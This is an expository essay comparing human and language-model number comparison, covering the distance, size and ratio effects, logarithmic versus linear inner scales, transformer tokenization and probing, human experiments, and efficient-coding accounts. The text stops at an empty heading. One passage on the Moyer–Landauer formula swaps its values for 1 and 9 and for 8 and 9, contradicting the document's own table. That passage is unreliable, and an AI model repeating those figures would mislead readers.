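# Do neural networks compare quantities the way people do?

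## The question and the concepts it needs

Number comparison is the task of deciding which of two numbers is larger, for example 8 or 9. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s because it is about the simplest thing a person can do with the meaning of a number. More recently, machine-learning researchers have studied it in neural networks, mainly large language models (networks that learn to continue text, the kind behind chatbots). People and current language models both answer "9" nearly every time, but it is less clear whether they reach that answer in the same way.

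The question of how people compare numbers goes back to Moyer and Landauer's *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (1967). Educated adults make almost no mistakes when comparing two digits, but they could reach the answer by different processes. They might judge digits as they judge the brightness of two lamps, by comparing two points on an inner continuum. They might remember the answer for every pair, since the digits 1 to 9 form only 36 pairs. Or they might count from one digit to the other. Counting should take longer for distant pairs, but people are slower on close ones, which is why most later work favoured the continuum. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, describe a serious rival to that view, in which number symbols form a network, a little like words in a mental dictionary. Speed then depends on how often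 a person has met each symbol and how strongly they associate it with "large" or "small".

A language model is easier to inspect because researchers can read every value inside the network while it runs. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a comparison step by step in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small, freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In outline, the network gives each number a position along a line, brings both positions together in one place, and then uses a handful of units to work out which number is larger. This closely resembles an inner continuum, but the test pairs were two-digit numbers at least ten apart, so the result does not strictly cover 8 and 9.

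### Distance, size and ratio

A number's magnitude is how large it is, however it is written, so "8" and "eight" have the same magnitude. People show three regularities when they compare magnitudes. The distance effect is that numbers are easier to compare the further apart they are, so 1 and 9 are easier than 1 and 2. The size effect is that, at the same distance, small numbers are easier to compare than large ones, so 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9. The ratio effect is that numbers are easier to compare the greater the ratio of the larger to the smaller.

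*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) follows a long tradition in treating all of these as signs of one structure, the mental number line. The hypothesis is that people place numbers on an ordered, analogue inner scale. In the usual version, the scale is logarithmically compressed, so equal ratios take up equal space, whereas on an ordinary ruler equal differences do. The natural logarithms of 1 and 2 are 0 and 0.69, so these numbers lie 0.69 apart. The logarithms of 8 and 9 are 2.08 and 2.20, so they lie only 0.12 apart.

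| Pair | Difference | Larger ÷ smaller | Gap on a natural-log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| 80 and 90 | 10 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| 80 and 81 | 1 | 1.0125 | 0.01 |

All of the effects follow if the ease of a comparison depends only on the gap in the last column. The difference between 80 and 90 is ten times that between 8 and 9, but both pairs should be equally hard to compare, because the gap between two logarithms is the logarithm of the numbers' ratio, which is the same for both pairs.

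The effects do not establish logarithmic spacing on their own, because an evenly spaced scale would produce much the same pattern if its positions became blurrier in proportion to the number. Single digits are also a poor test of which effect is at work. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation of −0.84 between difference and ratio (defined there as the smaller number over the larger) across the 36 pairs from 1 to 9, so a study that uses only those pairs can easily mistake one effect for the other.

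The Weber fraction measures how fine a scale is by the relative difference two magnitudes need before someone can tell them apart at a set level of accuracy. A value of 0.20, the example in Cacioli (2026), *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, means a difference of about 20 per cent, such as 100 against 120. The idea comes from the study of the senses, and it suits the approximate number system, which people share with many animals and use to judge roughly how many things there are without counting. Researchers dispute whether people also process written digits through that system. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, asked how a scale with a Weber fraction of about 0.11 could separate 8 from 9 as reliably as people do.

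Individual digits, as well as overall magnitude, could also guide a comparison. The numbers 53 and 68 are 15 apart, as are 47 and 62, and a logarithmic scale makes the second pair very slightly easier. But 68 has a larger tens digit and a larger units digit than 53, while 62 has a larger tens digit than 47 but a smaller units digit. People are faster when the larger number has the larger digit in both places. Psychologists call this the compatibility effect, and it suggests that people process the digits separately to some degree.

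A network might rely on the written form of numbers in ways that people do not. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Turning 100 into 900 takes one change, while turning 199 into 200 takes three. A periodic code represents a number as a position on one or more circles. For example, if the position on a circle represents the remainder after division by 10, 19 and 29 have the same position. This is convenient for arithmetic, but that position alone can't be used to decide which number is larger.

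### How a transformer gets from text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer never receives a magnitude as input. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the transformer each token's entry number in that vocabulary. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that in Llama 3, a model from Meta, "9" is entry 24 and "10" is entry 605. Those entry numbers don't indicate that ten is one more than nine, so the network has to learn this in training from how people use numerals in text.

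Models differ in how they split numerals into tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that 578 is a single token for Llama 3 but three tokens (5, 7, 8) for Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-style tokenizers as cutting longer numerals into groups of three from the left, which would turn 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups from the right, into 1, 234 and 567. When numerals are cut from the left, the token "123" stands for 123 in the numeral 123 but for 1,230,000 in 1234567.

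The network turns each token into a long list of values, which its layers revise one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 values. Layers revise a token's list partly by copying in information from earlier tokens, which is called attention, and partly by combining values within the list. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "the maximum of 8 and 9 is", the network can first compare the numbers at the token "9".

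The network uses its final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next token. If "9" gets 0.97 and "8" gets 0.02 (invented figures), the model will normally output "9". With larger numbers, the way numerals are split into tokens matters again. To name the larger of 62 and 47, a model with one-digit tokens only has to output "6" first, which it could do from the tens digits alone, while a model with a token for each whole number has to output "62" in a single step.

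A model that answers immediately has no useful reaction time to record, because it runs through the same layers to compare 8 and 9 as to compare 1 and 9. Researchers therefore need a substitute, and many count errors. In his study of categorical perception, Cacioli used the model's confidence in its choice. Hu and colleagues used the similarity between the hidden states for the two numbers, reasoning that similar states should be harder to tell apart. That may be reasonable, but a "distance effect" of this kind describes how the network arranges numbers, and a model could show it while answering every question correctly.

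Much of the evidence about models comes from methods that look at hidden states directly:

- A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property, such as magnitude, off hidden states. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted weighted sums of the values to the logarithm of each number, and they caution that a successful probe reveals what a network represents without showing that the network uses it.
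- Representational similarity analysis compares the pattern of distances between hidden states with the pattern a theory predicts. A logarithmic theory, for instance, puts 1 and 2 almost six times as far apart as 8 and 9. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) classes the method as correlational, and it can pick up activity that has no bearing on behaviour.
- A causal intervention changes the network's internal activity to see whether the answer changes. Hindupur and colleagues give the example of copying activity from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, after which the model names 3 as the maximum. This is better evidence of use, although it shows only that the activity is enough to move the answer; the network may have other routes to the same result.

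### Three ways to be alike

Two systems that compare numbers can make the same errors, arrange numbers the same way internally, or follow the same procedure to get from the numbers to the answer. Sharing one of these features does not mean that they share the others.

A device could compare two different numbers from 1 to 9 by placing each on a scale at its natural logarithm, adding a little random error to both positions, and picking the number that lands further along. It would confuse 8 and 9 much more often than 1 and 2. A lookup table could store the device's error rate for each of the 36 pairs and give the wrong answer exactly that often. Nobody could tell the two apart from their answers alone, even though the table contains no scale and follows a completely different procedure.

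The device could also keep its logarithmic positions but take its answers from an error-free table. A probe would still find the positions, and similarity analysis would still show a logarithmic scale, but the positions would not affect the answers and the device would make no errors. Alternatively, the device could keep only the procedure of picking the further of two noisy positions, with the numbers evenly spaced and the noise equal everywhere. It would then have a distance effect, because 1 and 9 would be easier to compare than 8 and 9, but no size effect, because 8 and 9 would be exactly as hard to compare as 1 and 2.

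The same problem arises in real research. When Krajcsi and colleagues wrote down formulas for the noisy scale and for the network of symbols, the predictions for pairs from 1 to 9 correlated at −0.89 (negative only because one formula rises with difficulty and the other falls). So even a perfect match to the human pattern would not show that a model contains a mental number line. Finding a number line in the model would not show how it makes its comparisons, either. In his work on Weber's law, Cacioli found logarithmic arrangements of durations and distances in models that compared them at chance, and Hindupur and colleagues found numbers lying along a curve in a model whose comparisons relied on a single straight direction. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) makes the general point that matching behaviour does not guarantee matching representations.

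Researchers can measure distances between a model's hidden states, but they infer how people mentally arrange quantities largely from response times and errors, and psychologists disagree about that inference. To claim that a model "has a human-like number line" is therefore to compare a measurement with a contested hypothesis. Claims about errors are less uncertain because people and models can take nearly the same test.

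### Why the answer might matter

Which kind of likeness matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "black-box" checks, which look only at an AI system's behaviour, from "white-box" checks, which examine its internal activity. Human-like errors would be useful to a supervisor with only black-box access, because they suggest which answers to check. The supervisor could trust the model on 200 against 900 and double-check 899 against 900. But this extrapolates from the cases somebody tested. If the model's procedure actually relies on spelling or single digits, its mistakes may turn up where a person would never think to check.

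Similar reasoning applies to explanation. "It compared the two amounts and the second was larger" is easy to follow, but it is misleading unless the model does something of the kind.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that researchers could steer a model's comparisons of metric lengths more effectively through separate internal variables for the difference in number and the difference in unit than through the overall lengths. Suppose a model weighs these two differences when comparing 900 metres with 1 kilometre. On a natural-log scale, the difference in number favours 900 metres by 6.80 and the difference in unit favours 1 kilometre by 6.91. The margin for the correct answer is 0.11, so giving the number 2 per cent too much weight would reverse the result. A person who converts to metres first compares 900 with 1,000, which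 should be easy.

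## Experiments on how people compare numbers

### Single digits

In a typical experiment, two digits appear on a screen and the participant presses a key on the side of the larger one as fast as possible. Adults rarely choose wrongly, so response times are more informative than errors. Moyer and Landauer proposed that response time rises with the logarithm of the larger number divided by the difference between the two. This logarithm is 0.12 for 1 and 9 but 0.69 for 1 and 2, so the formula predicts slower responses when the numbers are closer together (the distance effect). It is 2.20 for 8 and 9, so the formula also predicts slower responses for larger numbers the same distance apart (the size effect). The prediction depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

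*Is Numerical Comparison Digital?* (Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler, 1990) lists many replications of the distance effect, with digits (Parkman, 1971, among others), two-digit numbers, dots and the sizes of named objects. People show the effect even for abstract orderings that correspond to nothing physical. It is therefore fairly weak evidence for a scale of magnitudes, since any well-learned order may produce it.

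A more recent experiment by Krajcsi and colleagues measured the sizes of the effects. Eighteen students each completed 720 trials, comparing every pair of digits from 1 to 9, and made errors on 2.5 per cent of trials. Response time fell by about 20 milliseconds for each extra unit of distance between the digits (95 per cent interval 15.5 to 23.6) and rose by about 7 milliseconds for each extra unit in their sum (4.8 to 9.1). These slopes imply that comparing 8 with 9 takes nearly 100 milliseconds longer than comparing 1 with 2, and that comparing 4 with 5 takes about 130 milliseconds longer than comparing 1 with 9.

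### Dots and the Weber fraction

Arrays of dots let people compare numbers without symbols, and people usually answer too quickly to have counted. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, describes a 2004 experiment in which he, Manuela Piazza and others asked adults whether an array held more or fewer dots than a reference of 16 or 32. When the reference doubled, the curve of answers stretched by a factor of two, as expected if only the ratio between the numbers matters. The estimated Weber fraction was 0.174. A second task, in which people judged whether the number was the same as the reference, gave 0.170.

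Other estimates of the adult Weber fraction are roughly similar but vary a good deal. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* (2024) reports a mean of 0.20 for reference numbers between 16 and 32, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between people. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* gives 0.11 to 0.15 for educated adults and a slightly larger value for the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words. Precision improves with age. *Why do we differ in number sense?* reports that the Weber fraction falls from 1.0 at six months to 0.11 in adulthood. In the meta-analysis *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks*, the correlation between average age and Weber fraction was −0.41 across 115 samples.

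Some of the variation may come from different definitions of the Weber fraction. *Why do we differ in number sense?* bases it on the smallest difference a person can detect, so someone who can just tell 5 dots from 7 scores (7 − 5) / 5, or 0.4. In the experiment with references of 16 and 32, it was the spread of the noise on the inner scale. The two definitions can give similar figures, since someone with a spread of 0.4 would be right on 5 against 7 roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the task. But the smallest detectable difference depends on how often someone must be right to count as detecting it, so researchers who set different standards would report different figures for the same person.

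More dots usually cover more area or spread over more of the screen, so a person doing a dot task could judge those properties instead of number. In *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity* (2013), Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues tested seven-year-olds and adults with stricter visual controls than usual, and argued that earlier studies had never ruled out this possibility. No set of arrays can remove every such cue at once. The dependence on ratio is well established, but it is less certain that the Weber fraction measures only a sense of number.

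When people see one, two or three objects, they can tell how many there are quickly and almost without error, which psychologists call subitizing. Choo and Franconeri (2013), in *Enumeration of small collections violates Weber's law*, argue that people are more precise with these small sets than the proportional differences between the numbers can explain. Those differences are larger for small numbers, since 3 is 50 per cent more than 2 while 11 is only 10 per cent more than 10.

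### Two scales that predict the same answers

There are two standard proposals for the inner scale on which people may compare numbers of dots. On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, a number *a* is represented at ln *a* plus a random error whose standard deviation σ is the same for all numbers. On a linear scale with proportional noise, *a* is represented at *a* plus a random error with standard deviation *w* × *a*, so the typical error is twice as large for 20 as for 10. In both cases, the person picks the number whose represented value is higher.

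How often this gives the right answer depends on d′ ("d-prime"), the separation between the two average positions divided by the spread of the noise in their difference. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the two proposals give:

Logarithmic scale, constant noise: d′ = |ln *a* − ln *b*| / (√2 σ)

Linear scale, proportional noise: d′ = |*a* − *b*| / (*w* √(*a*² + *b*²))

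For 10 against 12, with σ and *w* both at 0.15, d′ is 0.86 on the logarithmic scale and 0.85 on the linear one. The predicted accuracies are 80.5 and 80.3 per cent, and an experimenter would need hundreds of thousands of trials to detect the difference. Even then, the results would not show which scale people use, because researchers estimate σ and *w* from the answers, and a slightly smaller *w* would make the two predictions equal. Each formula also gives the same d′ for 20 against 24 as for 10 against 12, because it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

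The two models diverge more when the numbers are far apart, but both then predict almost no errors. For 10 against 20, the logarithmic model predicts about 5 errors in 10,000 trials and the linear model about 14. Dehaene concludes that the two models are practically interchangeable for predicting comparisons, and both fit data that Pierre Pica and colleagues collected in 2004 from French and Mundurucu adults and children.

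### Evidence from neurons

Recordings from the brain are one way to avoid this problem. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, trained two rhesus monkeys to look at a display of dots, remember the number for one second, and release a lever when a display with the same number appeared. They recorded from 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex while the monkeys did this task with one to five dots. Of these cells, 131 were tuned to a particular number while the display was visible and 111 during the delay. A cell tuned to 3 fired most for three dots, less for two or four, and least for one or five.

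If the scale is logarithmic with constant noise, these tuning curves should be symmetric and equally wide on a logarithmic axis, but lopsided on a linear one. Nieder and Miller fitted a symmetric bell curve to the firing rates on four axes. While the dots were visible, the average quality of fit (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on a linear axis, 0.83 and 0.86 on two moderately compressed axes, and 0.89 on a logarithmic one. The axes ranked in the same order for the monkeys' choices, but the fits ranged only from 0.93 to 0.98. The widths of the curves were also roughly constant on the logarithmic axis.

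This is reasonable evidence for compression in monkeys but weaker evidence for a logarithm in particular, since the moderately compressed axes did nearly as well. The range of one to five was also narrow. Dehaene cites later recordings by Nieder and Merten with up to 30 dots, in which fewer and fewer cells preferred the larger numbers, as expected on a logarithmic scale.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel has objected that even the recordings can't decide the question. If each cell were an ideal detector that read from a linear scale with proportional noise, it would show the same lopsided curves. Dehaene replies that this assumes another scale behind the one researchers have measured, and that the argument could go on forever. Dehaene's position seems more useful in practice, because a linear scale that never shows up in any recording explains nothing extra. But the argument is about how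 monkeys represent dots, and it may not apply to people reading digits.

### Placing numbers on a line

Another approach is to ask people to mark where a number belongs on a line. If the line runs from 1 to 10, even spacing puts 5.5 in the middle, while logarithmic spacing puts about 3.2 there. *Money counts* (2025) summarises a 2008 study in which Dehaene and others gave the Mundurucu such a task. Participants with and without schooling placed Mundurucu number words roughly logarithmically. When the researchers used Portuguese number words, people with only a few years of school still did so, but those with more schooling spaced the numbers evenly.

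Children in industrialised countries seem to go through a similar change. According to *Fast or Slow?*, kindergarteners who place numbers on a line from 0 to 100 space the small ones too far apart, and their placements become mostly linear by about fourth grade. A common interpretation is that people start with a logarithmic scale and that education makes it linear.

Placements may not reveal an inner scale so directly. People may judge proportions relative to the ends of the line, which can distort their placements however the inner scale is spaced. Children's placements also fit a model with two straight segments, one for units and one for tens. And the schooled Mundurucu spaced the same quantities differently depending on the language, so a single fixed scale can't explain both spacings.

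*More linear than log?* (2022) contrasts the Mundurucu with the Yupno of Papua New Guinea, whose adults tended to put numbers at one end of the line or the other. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* argues from the Yupno results that people can have number concepts without mapping them onto a line. The Yupno results do not rule out an unconscious ordered scale, but they make the line-marking task a poor way to look for one.

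### Two-digit numbers

People may combine the digits of a two-digit number into a single magnitude before they compare it with another number, or they may compare the tens first and look at the units only if the tens are equal. If they compare the tens first, comparing 71 with 55 should take as long as comparing 79 with 55.

Dehaene and colleagues tested this with 35 French volunteers, who judged whether numbers from 11 to 99 were larger or smaller than 55. Response times fell fairly smoothly as the distance from 55 grew, with a correlation of 0.91 between response time and the logarithm of the distance. The units digit affected response times even when the tens digit settled the answer, and by about as much as its contribution to the distance would predict. This favours the account in which people compare two-digit numbers as wholes.

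People were disproportionately slow to respond to numbers in the fifties. Response times for 49 and 50 differed by 84 milliseconds, compared with about 13 milliseconds for nearby steps. A pure magnitude scale does not predict this jump. Dehaene and colleagues noted that a rival model, in which people compare tens and units simultaneously and the two results interfere, could also explain their data. To test between the models, they showed the two digits of a number at slightly different moments. Showing the units first did not increase their influence, which is evidence against the interference model.

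The compatibility effect, which Hans-Christoph Nuerk, Ulrich Weger and Klaus Willmes reported in 2001, later became the main evidence on the other side. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* gives their standard example: people compare 42 and 57, a compatible pair, faster and more accurately than 47 and 62, in which the smaller number has the larger units digit.

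This example alone is not decisive, because 42 and 57 are also slightly farther apart than the other pair on a logarithmic scale (0.31 against 0.28), which makes them easier to compare. The stronger evidence is that the effect remained even though the researchers matched the two types of pair overall for both ordinary and logarithmic distance. Comparing whole magnitudes on a single scale cannot produce this effect.

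Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, replicated the effect with 60 French speakers and also found an influence of French number words, in which 72 is literally "sixty-twelve". *Cognitive control in number processing* reports that the effect grows when the test includes more pairs such as 53 and 58, which differ only in their units, apparently because people give more weight to the units when they are useful. This could help explain the earlier results, because with a fixed standard of 55, the units matter only for numbers in the fifties.

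Many researchers now favour a hybrid account, which *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes as processing the whole number and its individual digits in parallel. People rely more on individual digits when numbers are longer. Dehaene and colleagues cite experiments with numbers of three to six digits, in which speed depended on whether the numbers had the same length and on the position of the first differing digit from the left. However, *Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing* (2024) found both distance and compatibility effects in numbers of up to four digits or more, so magnitude still has some effect.

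### Whether digits need an inner scale at all

So far the evidence for a compressed scale is strong for dots and mixed for written numbers. In the rival account, the effects with digits have other causes. Small numbers are much more common than large ones in everyday life, and people generally process familiar symbols faster, so practice alone could produce the size effect. The distance effect could come from associations. If someone compares all pairs from 1 to 9 equally often, 9 is the larger number every time, 8 is larger 87.5 per cent of the time and 7 is larger 75 per cent of the time. Digits that are far apart differ more in how strongly they are associated with "larger", which would make the choice easier.

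Computer simulations suggest that size and distance effects could arise without compression or noise that grows with the numbers. Krajcsi and colleagues discuss a neural network that represents numbers internally at evenly spaced, equally blurred positions. It shows a size effect only if small numbers appear in its input more often than large ones. Its distance effect comes from the strength of the connections between the numbers and the responses.

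Even spacing also fits some results that compression explains badly. Seeing a 3 just before naming a 5 speeds people up as much as seeing a 7 does, although 7 is closer to 5 on a logarithmic scale. People also show no size effect when they name small numbers or judge them odd or even. Part of this disagreement is about words, since evenly spaced, overlapping positions could still be called a mental number line. The substantive claim is that the size effect does not come from the shape of the scale.

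The two accounts are hard to tell apart using ordinary digits, because people have seen 1 more often than 9 all their lives. When Krajcsi and colleagues fitted both accounts to response times for these digits, Moyer and Landauer's formula explained 88 per cent of the variation between pairs, and a formula based on distance and frequency explained 89 per cent. They therefore taught students nine unfamiliar characters as new symbols for 1 to 9. Fourteen students then compared pairs of these symbols, with every symbol appearing equally often. Another 13 saw the symbols for small numbers more often, roughly as in everyday life.

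| | Ordinary digits | New symbols, equally frequent | New symbols, small numbers more frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per unit of distance (ms) | −24 to −16 | −74 to −26 | −56 to −29 |
| Change in time per unit of sum (ms) | 5 to 9 | −27 to 14 | 28 to 50 |
| Change in error rate per unit of sum (percentage points) | 0.30 to 0.59 | −0.15 to 0.06 | 0.20 to 0.68 |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals. Both groups had a distance effect, but only the group with unequal frequencies had a clear size effect. The errors are better evidence than the response times because, in the equal-frequency group, the interval for errors excludes the size effect found with ordinary digits, while the interval for response times is wide enough to include it.

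Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, used new symbols in a similar way to test the distance effect. They left some numbers out of the session. If only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 appear, then 3 is the larger number in 40 per cent of its pairs and 7 in 60 per cent. In how strongly they are associated with being larger, 3 and 7 are then as close as 2 and 3, although the values of 3 and 7 are four apart. The distance effect followed these associations more closely than the values.

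In their 2026 experiments, Krajcsi and Kojouharova got different results with dots. They first showed 28 students arrays of 5, 10, 15, 35, 40 and 45 dots, again with a gap in the middle. This time, the values explained 62 per cent of the variation in average response times and the associations only 44 per cent. In a second experiment, with 61 students, the size effect persisted even when large arrays appeared most often. How often an array appeared slightly changed response times but not errors, and this influence faded during the session. The difference between these results and those for digits is probably the best argument that people use different processes for dots and digits, because the manipulations were similar.

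### Replies from defenders of the scale

A defender could object that participants may have learned the new symbols as an ordered list, like letters of the alphabet, without associating them with magnitudes. In that case, the experiment would reveal little about how people compare numbers. Krajcsi and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked whether seeing a new symbol sped up responses to an ordinary digit of similar value. In the equal-frequency group, the effect on response times was in the expected direction but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), so it doesn't rule out the objection.

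Another reply is Dehaene's 2007 suggestion that learning number symbols makes the mental number line more precise and shifts it from logarithmic to linear. Greater precision would help to explain why people separate 8 from 9 so reliably, although the linear formula predicts more than 20 per cent errors on that pair with a Weber fraction of 0.11, the value that matches people's average error rate on digits. But a more linear and precise scale also predicts a weaker size effect, so something else, such as frequency, may be needed to explain the rest of the effect. A lifetime of meeting mostly small numbers could itself have shaped a compressed scale, so frequency and compression are not strict alternatives.

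The newest evidence comes from differences between people. If the distance and size effects come from one scale, someone with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, tested this in three experiments with two-digit numbers, decimals and dots. The two effects correlated for dots but not for written numbers, as the rival account predicts. However, they did correlate among participants who individually showed both effects with written numbers. Noisy measurements can also hide a real correlation, so these results are only moderate evidence against a shared scale.

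Their first experiment, in which 33 people compared numbers from 11 to 99 with 55, also tested for compression more directly. If the scale is compressed, response times should change more steeply below 55 than above it, and they did, both for dots (8.8 against 7.0 milliseconds per unit) and for written numbers (3.6 against 2.3). Responses should also be slower above 55, but this happened only with dots (815 against 743 milliseconds). With written numbers, people were slightly faster above 55 (556 against 568 milliseconds). Dehaene and colleagues found a similar result in 1990 for numbers close to 55, although their participants were all right-handed and always pressed the right-hand key for "larger", which may have contributed.

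### What a human-like comparer should show

Taken together, the experiments suggest separate tests for dots and for written numbers:

- With arrays of more than a few dots, accuracy should depend on the ratio, so that 10 against 12 is as hard as 20 against 24. A Weber fraction between about 0.11 and 0.20 would be typical of an adult, if the researchers define it as the spread of the noise.
- With one to three objects, the comparer should be more precise than that Weber fraction predicts.
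- With single digits, it should make few errors but still find close pairs harder than distant ones, and large pairs harder than small ones.
- If researchers train it on new symbols that all appear equally often, the size effect should shrink or disappear while the distance effect remains. The same change with dots should make little difference.
- With two-digit numbers, overall distance should matter, and pairs like 47 and 62 should be harder than pairs like 42 and 57 even after matching for ordinary and logarithmic distance. The penalty should grow when the units decide more of the comparisons.
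- With three or more digits, the length of the numbers and the position of the first differing digit should have a large influence.
- No particular spacing of its inner scale should count as a requirement, because a logarithmic scale and a linear scale with proportional noise give nearly the same answers.

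## Why number statistics could produce a logarithmic code

Recordings from monkeys' brains suggest a roughly logarithmic scale for numbers, and several studies report the same inside language models, although people's answers could be explained without such a scale. A popular explanation for the resemblance is that brains and models both encounter small numbers much more often than large ones. This applies efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited capacity should give its finest resolution to the values it encounters most often.

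### From frequencies to a scale

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, worked out what this idea implies for a population of neurons. Suppose *N* cells represent a quantity *s*, and *p*(*s*) is how often each value occurs. Each cell fires most for its own preferred value, but its firing is noisy, so two nearby values can produce the same response. With a fixed number of cells and a fixed average firing rate *R*, the system has to settle how densely to pack cells around each value, *d*(*s*), and how strongly they fire there, *g*(*s*). Densely packed cells also respond to a narrower range of values. The precision of the population at *s* is then roughly proportional to *d*(*s*)² × *g*(*s*). (Precision here means Fisher information, which limits how small a difference anyone could detect from the cells' activity.)

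The best arrangement, on their assumptions, is the one with the highest average logarithm of precision:

Maximise ∫ *p*(*s*) log[*d*(*s*)² *g*(*s*)] ds, with ∫ *d*(*s*) ds = *N* and ∫ *p*(*s*) *g*(*s*) ds = *R*

Adding a little density at *s* improves this average at a rate of 2*p*(*s*)/*d*(*s*). In the best arrangement this rate is the same at every value, because otherwise moving cells towards values with a higher rate would improve the average. Density is therefore proportional to frequency, with *d*(*s*) = *N* × *p*(*s*). By similar reasoning, *g* is constant. The smallest detectable difference is proportional to one over the square root of precision, and therefore to 1/*p*(*s*).

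A value's position on the inner scale is the number of cells that prefer smaller values, which is the running total of the frequency *p*(*s*). If *p*(*s*) falls as 1/*s*, this total is ln *s*, and the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to *s*. This is Weber's law, which Ganguli and Simoncelli mention as a special case.

The result depends on the objective. The average logarithm of precision stands in for mutual information, which measures how much the cells' activity reveals about which value occurred, regardless of how large a mistake is. If the aim is to minimise squared error instead, large mistakes count for more, and the smallest detectable difference varies only as *p*(*s*) to the power −1/4. With frequencies that fall as 1/*s*, the inner scale is then *s*^0.75, which is much closer to even spacing than to a logarithm. A logarithmic scale under that objective would require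 frequencies to fall as 1/*s*⁴.

Ganguli and Simoncelli defend maximising information as an objective for early sensory processing, but doubt that it explains the later stages that produce actions. Comparing written numerals relies on processing well beyond those early stages, so applying the result to it is somewhat speculative.

### How often numbers occur

Small numbers are more common than large ones. Cacioli cites Dehaene and Mehler's *Cross-linguistic regularities in the frequency of number words* (1992) for this, and made his own count in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In 500,000 documents he found 6,046,515 mentions of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Their frequency fell with size *s* roughly as 1/*s*^0.773, more slowly than 1/*s*.

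He also checked the counts against Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. The shares matched to within one or two percentage points. A smooth curve with exponent 0.773 would put a 1 first in only about 26 per cent of mentions, so the real counts probably don't follow a smooth curve. In another web collection, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Convergent Evolution*) found regular peaks in the frequencies of the numbers from 0 to 999, repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as expected if writers favour round numbers. Efficient coding, taken literally, would then give extra room to 50 and 100 as well as to small numbers.

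### How close this comes to a logarithm

If frequencies fall as 1/*s*^*a*, the running total is proportional to *s*^(1−*a*), except when *a* is exactly 1, where it is a logarithm. Cacioli's exponent of 0.773 therefore gives an inner scale of *s*^0.227. The distances from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 would be equal on a logarithmic scale, but on this scale they are about 0.69, 1.16, and 1.95.

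| Exponent *a* | Inner scale | Share for 1–10 | Share for 10–100 | Share for 100–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all numbers equally common) | *s* | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | *s*^0.5 | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.773 | *s*^0.227 | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| 1 | ln *s* | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | −*s*^−0.5 | 71% | 22% | 7% |

Cacioli argues that the gap between 0.773 and 1 does not matter, because Ganguli and Simoncelli's framework gives approximately logarithmic compression for any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5. That range seems too wide. At 0.5, the numbers from 100 to 1,000 get ten times as much room as those from 1 to 10, and at 1.5 they get a tenth as much. Ganguli and Simoncelli themselves link Weber's law to frequencies that fall approximately as 1/*s*.

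The case of 0.773 is more debatable. The resulting scale is much closer to a logarithm than to even spacing, and it keeps a size effect, with 1 and 2 about four times as far apart as 8 and 9 (almost six times on a logarithmic scale). But it breaks the rule that only ratios matter, because 80 and 90 would be 1.7 times as far apart as 8 and 9, and so easier to compare. Someone who needed a 20 per cent difference to tell numbers apart around 10 would need only about 7 per cent around 1,000.

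The models do not seem to follow this prediction either, since their scale in Cacioli's own measurements is about *s*^0.01, which is practically a logarithm. The derivation correctly predicts compression, but noticeably less than he found.

### Frequencies and number lines across models

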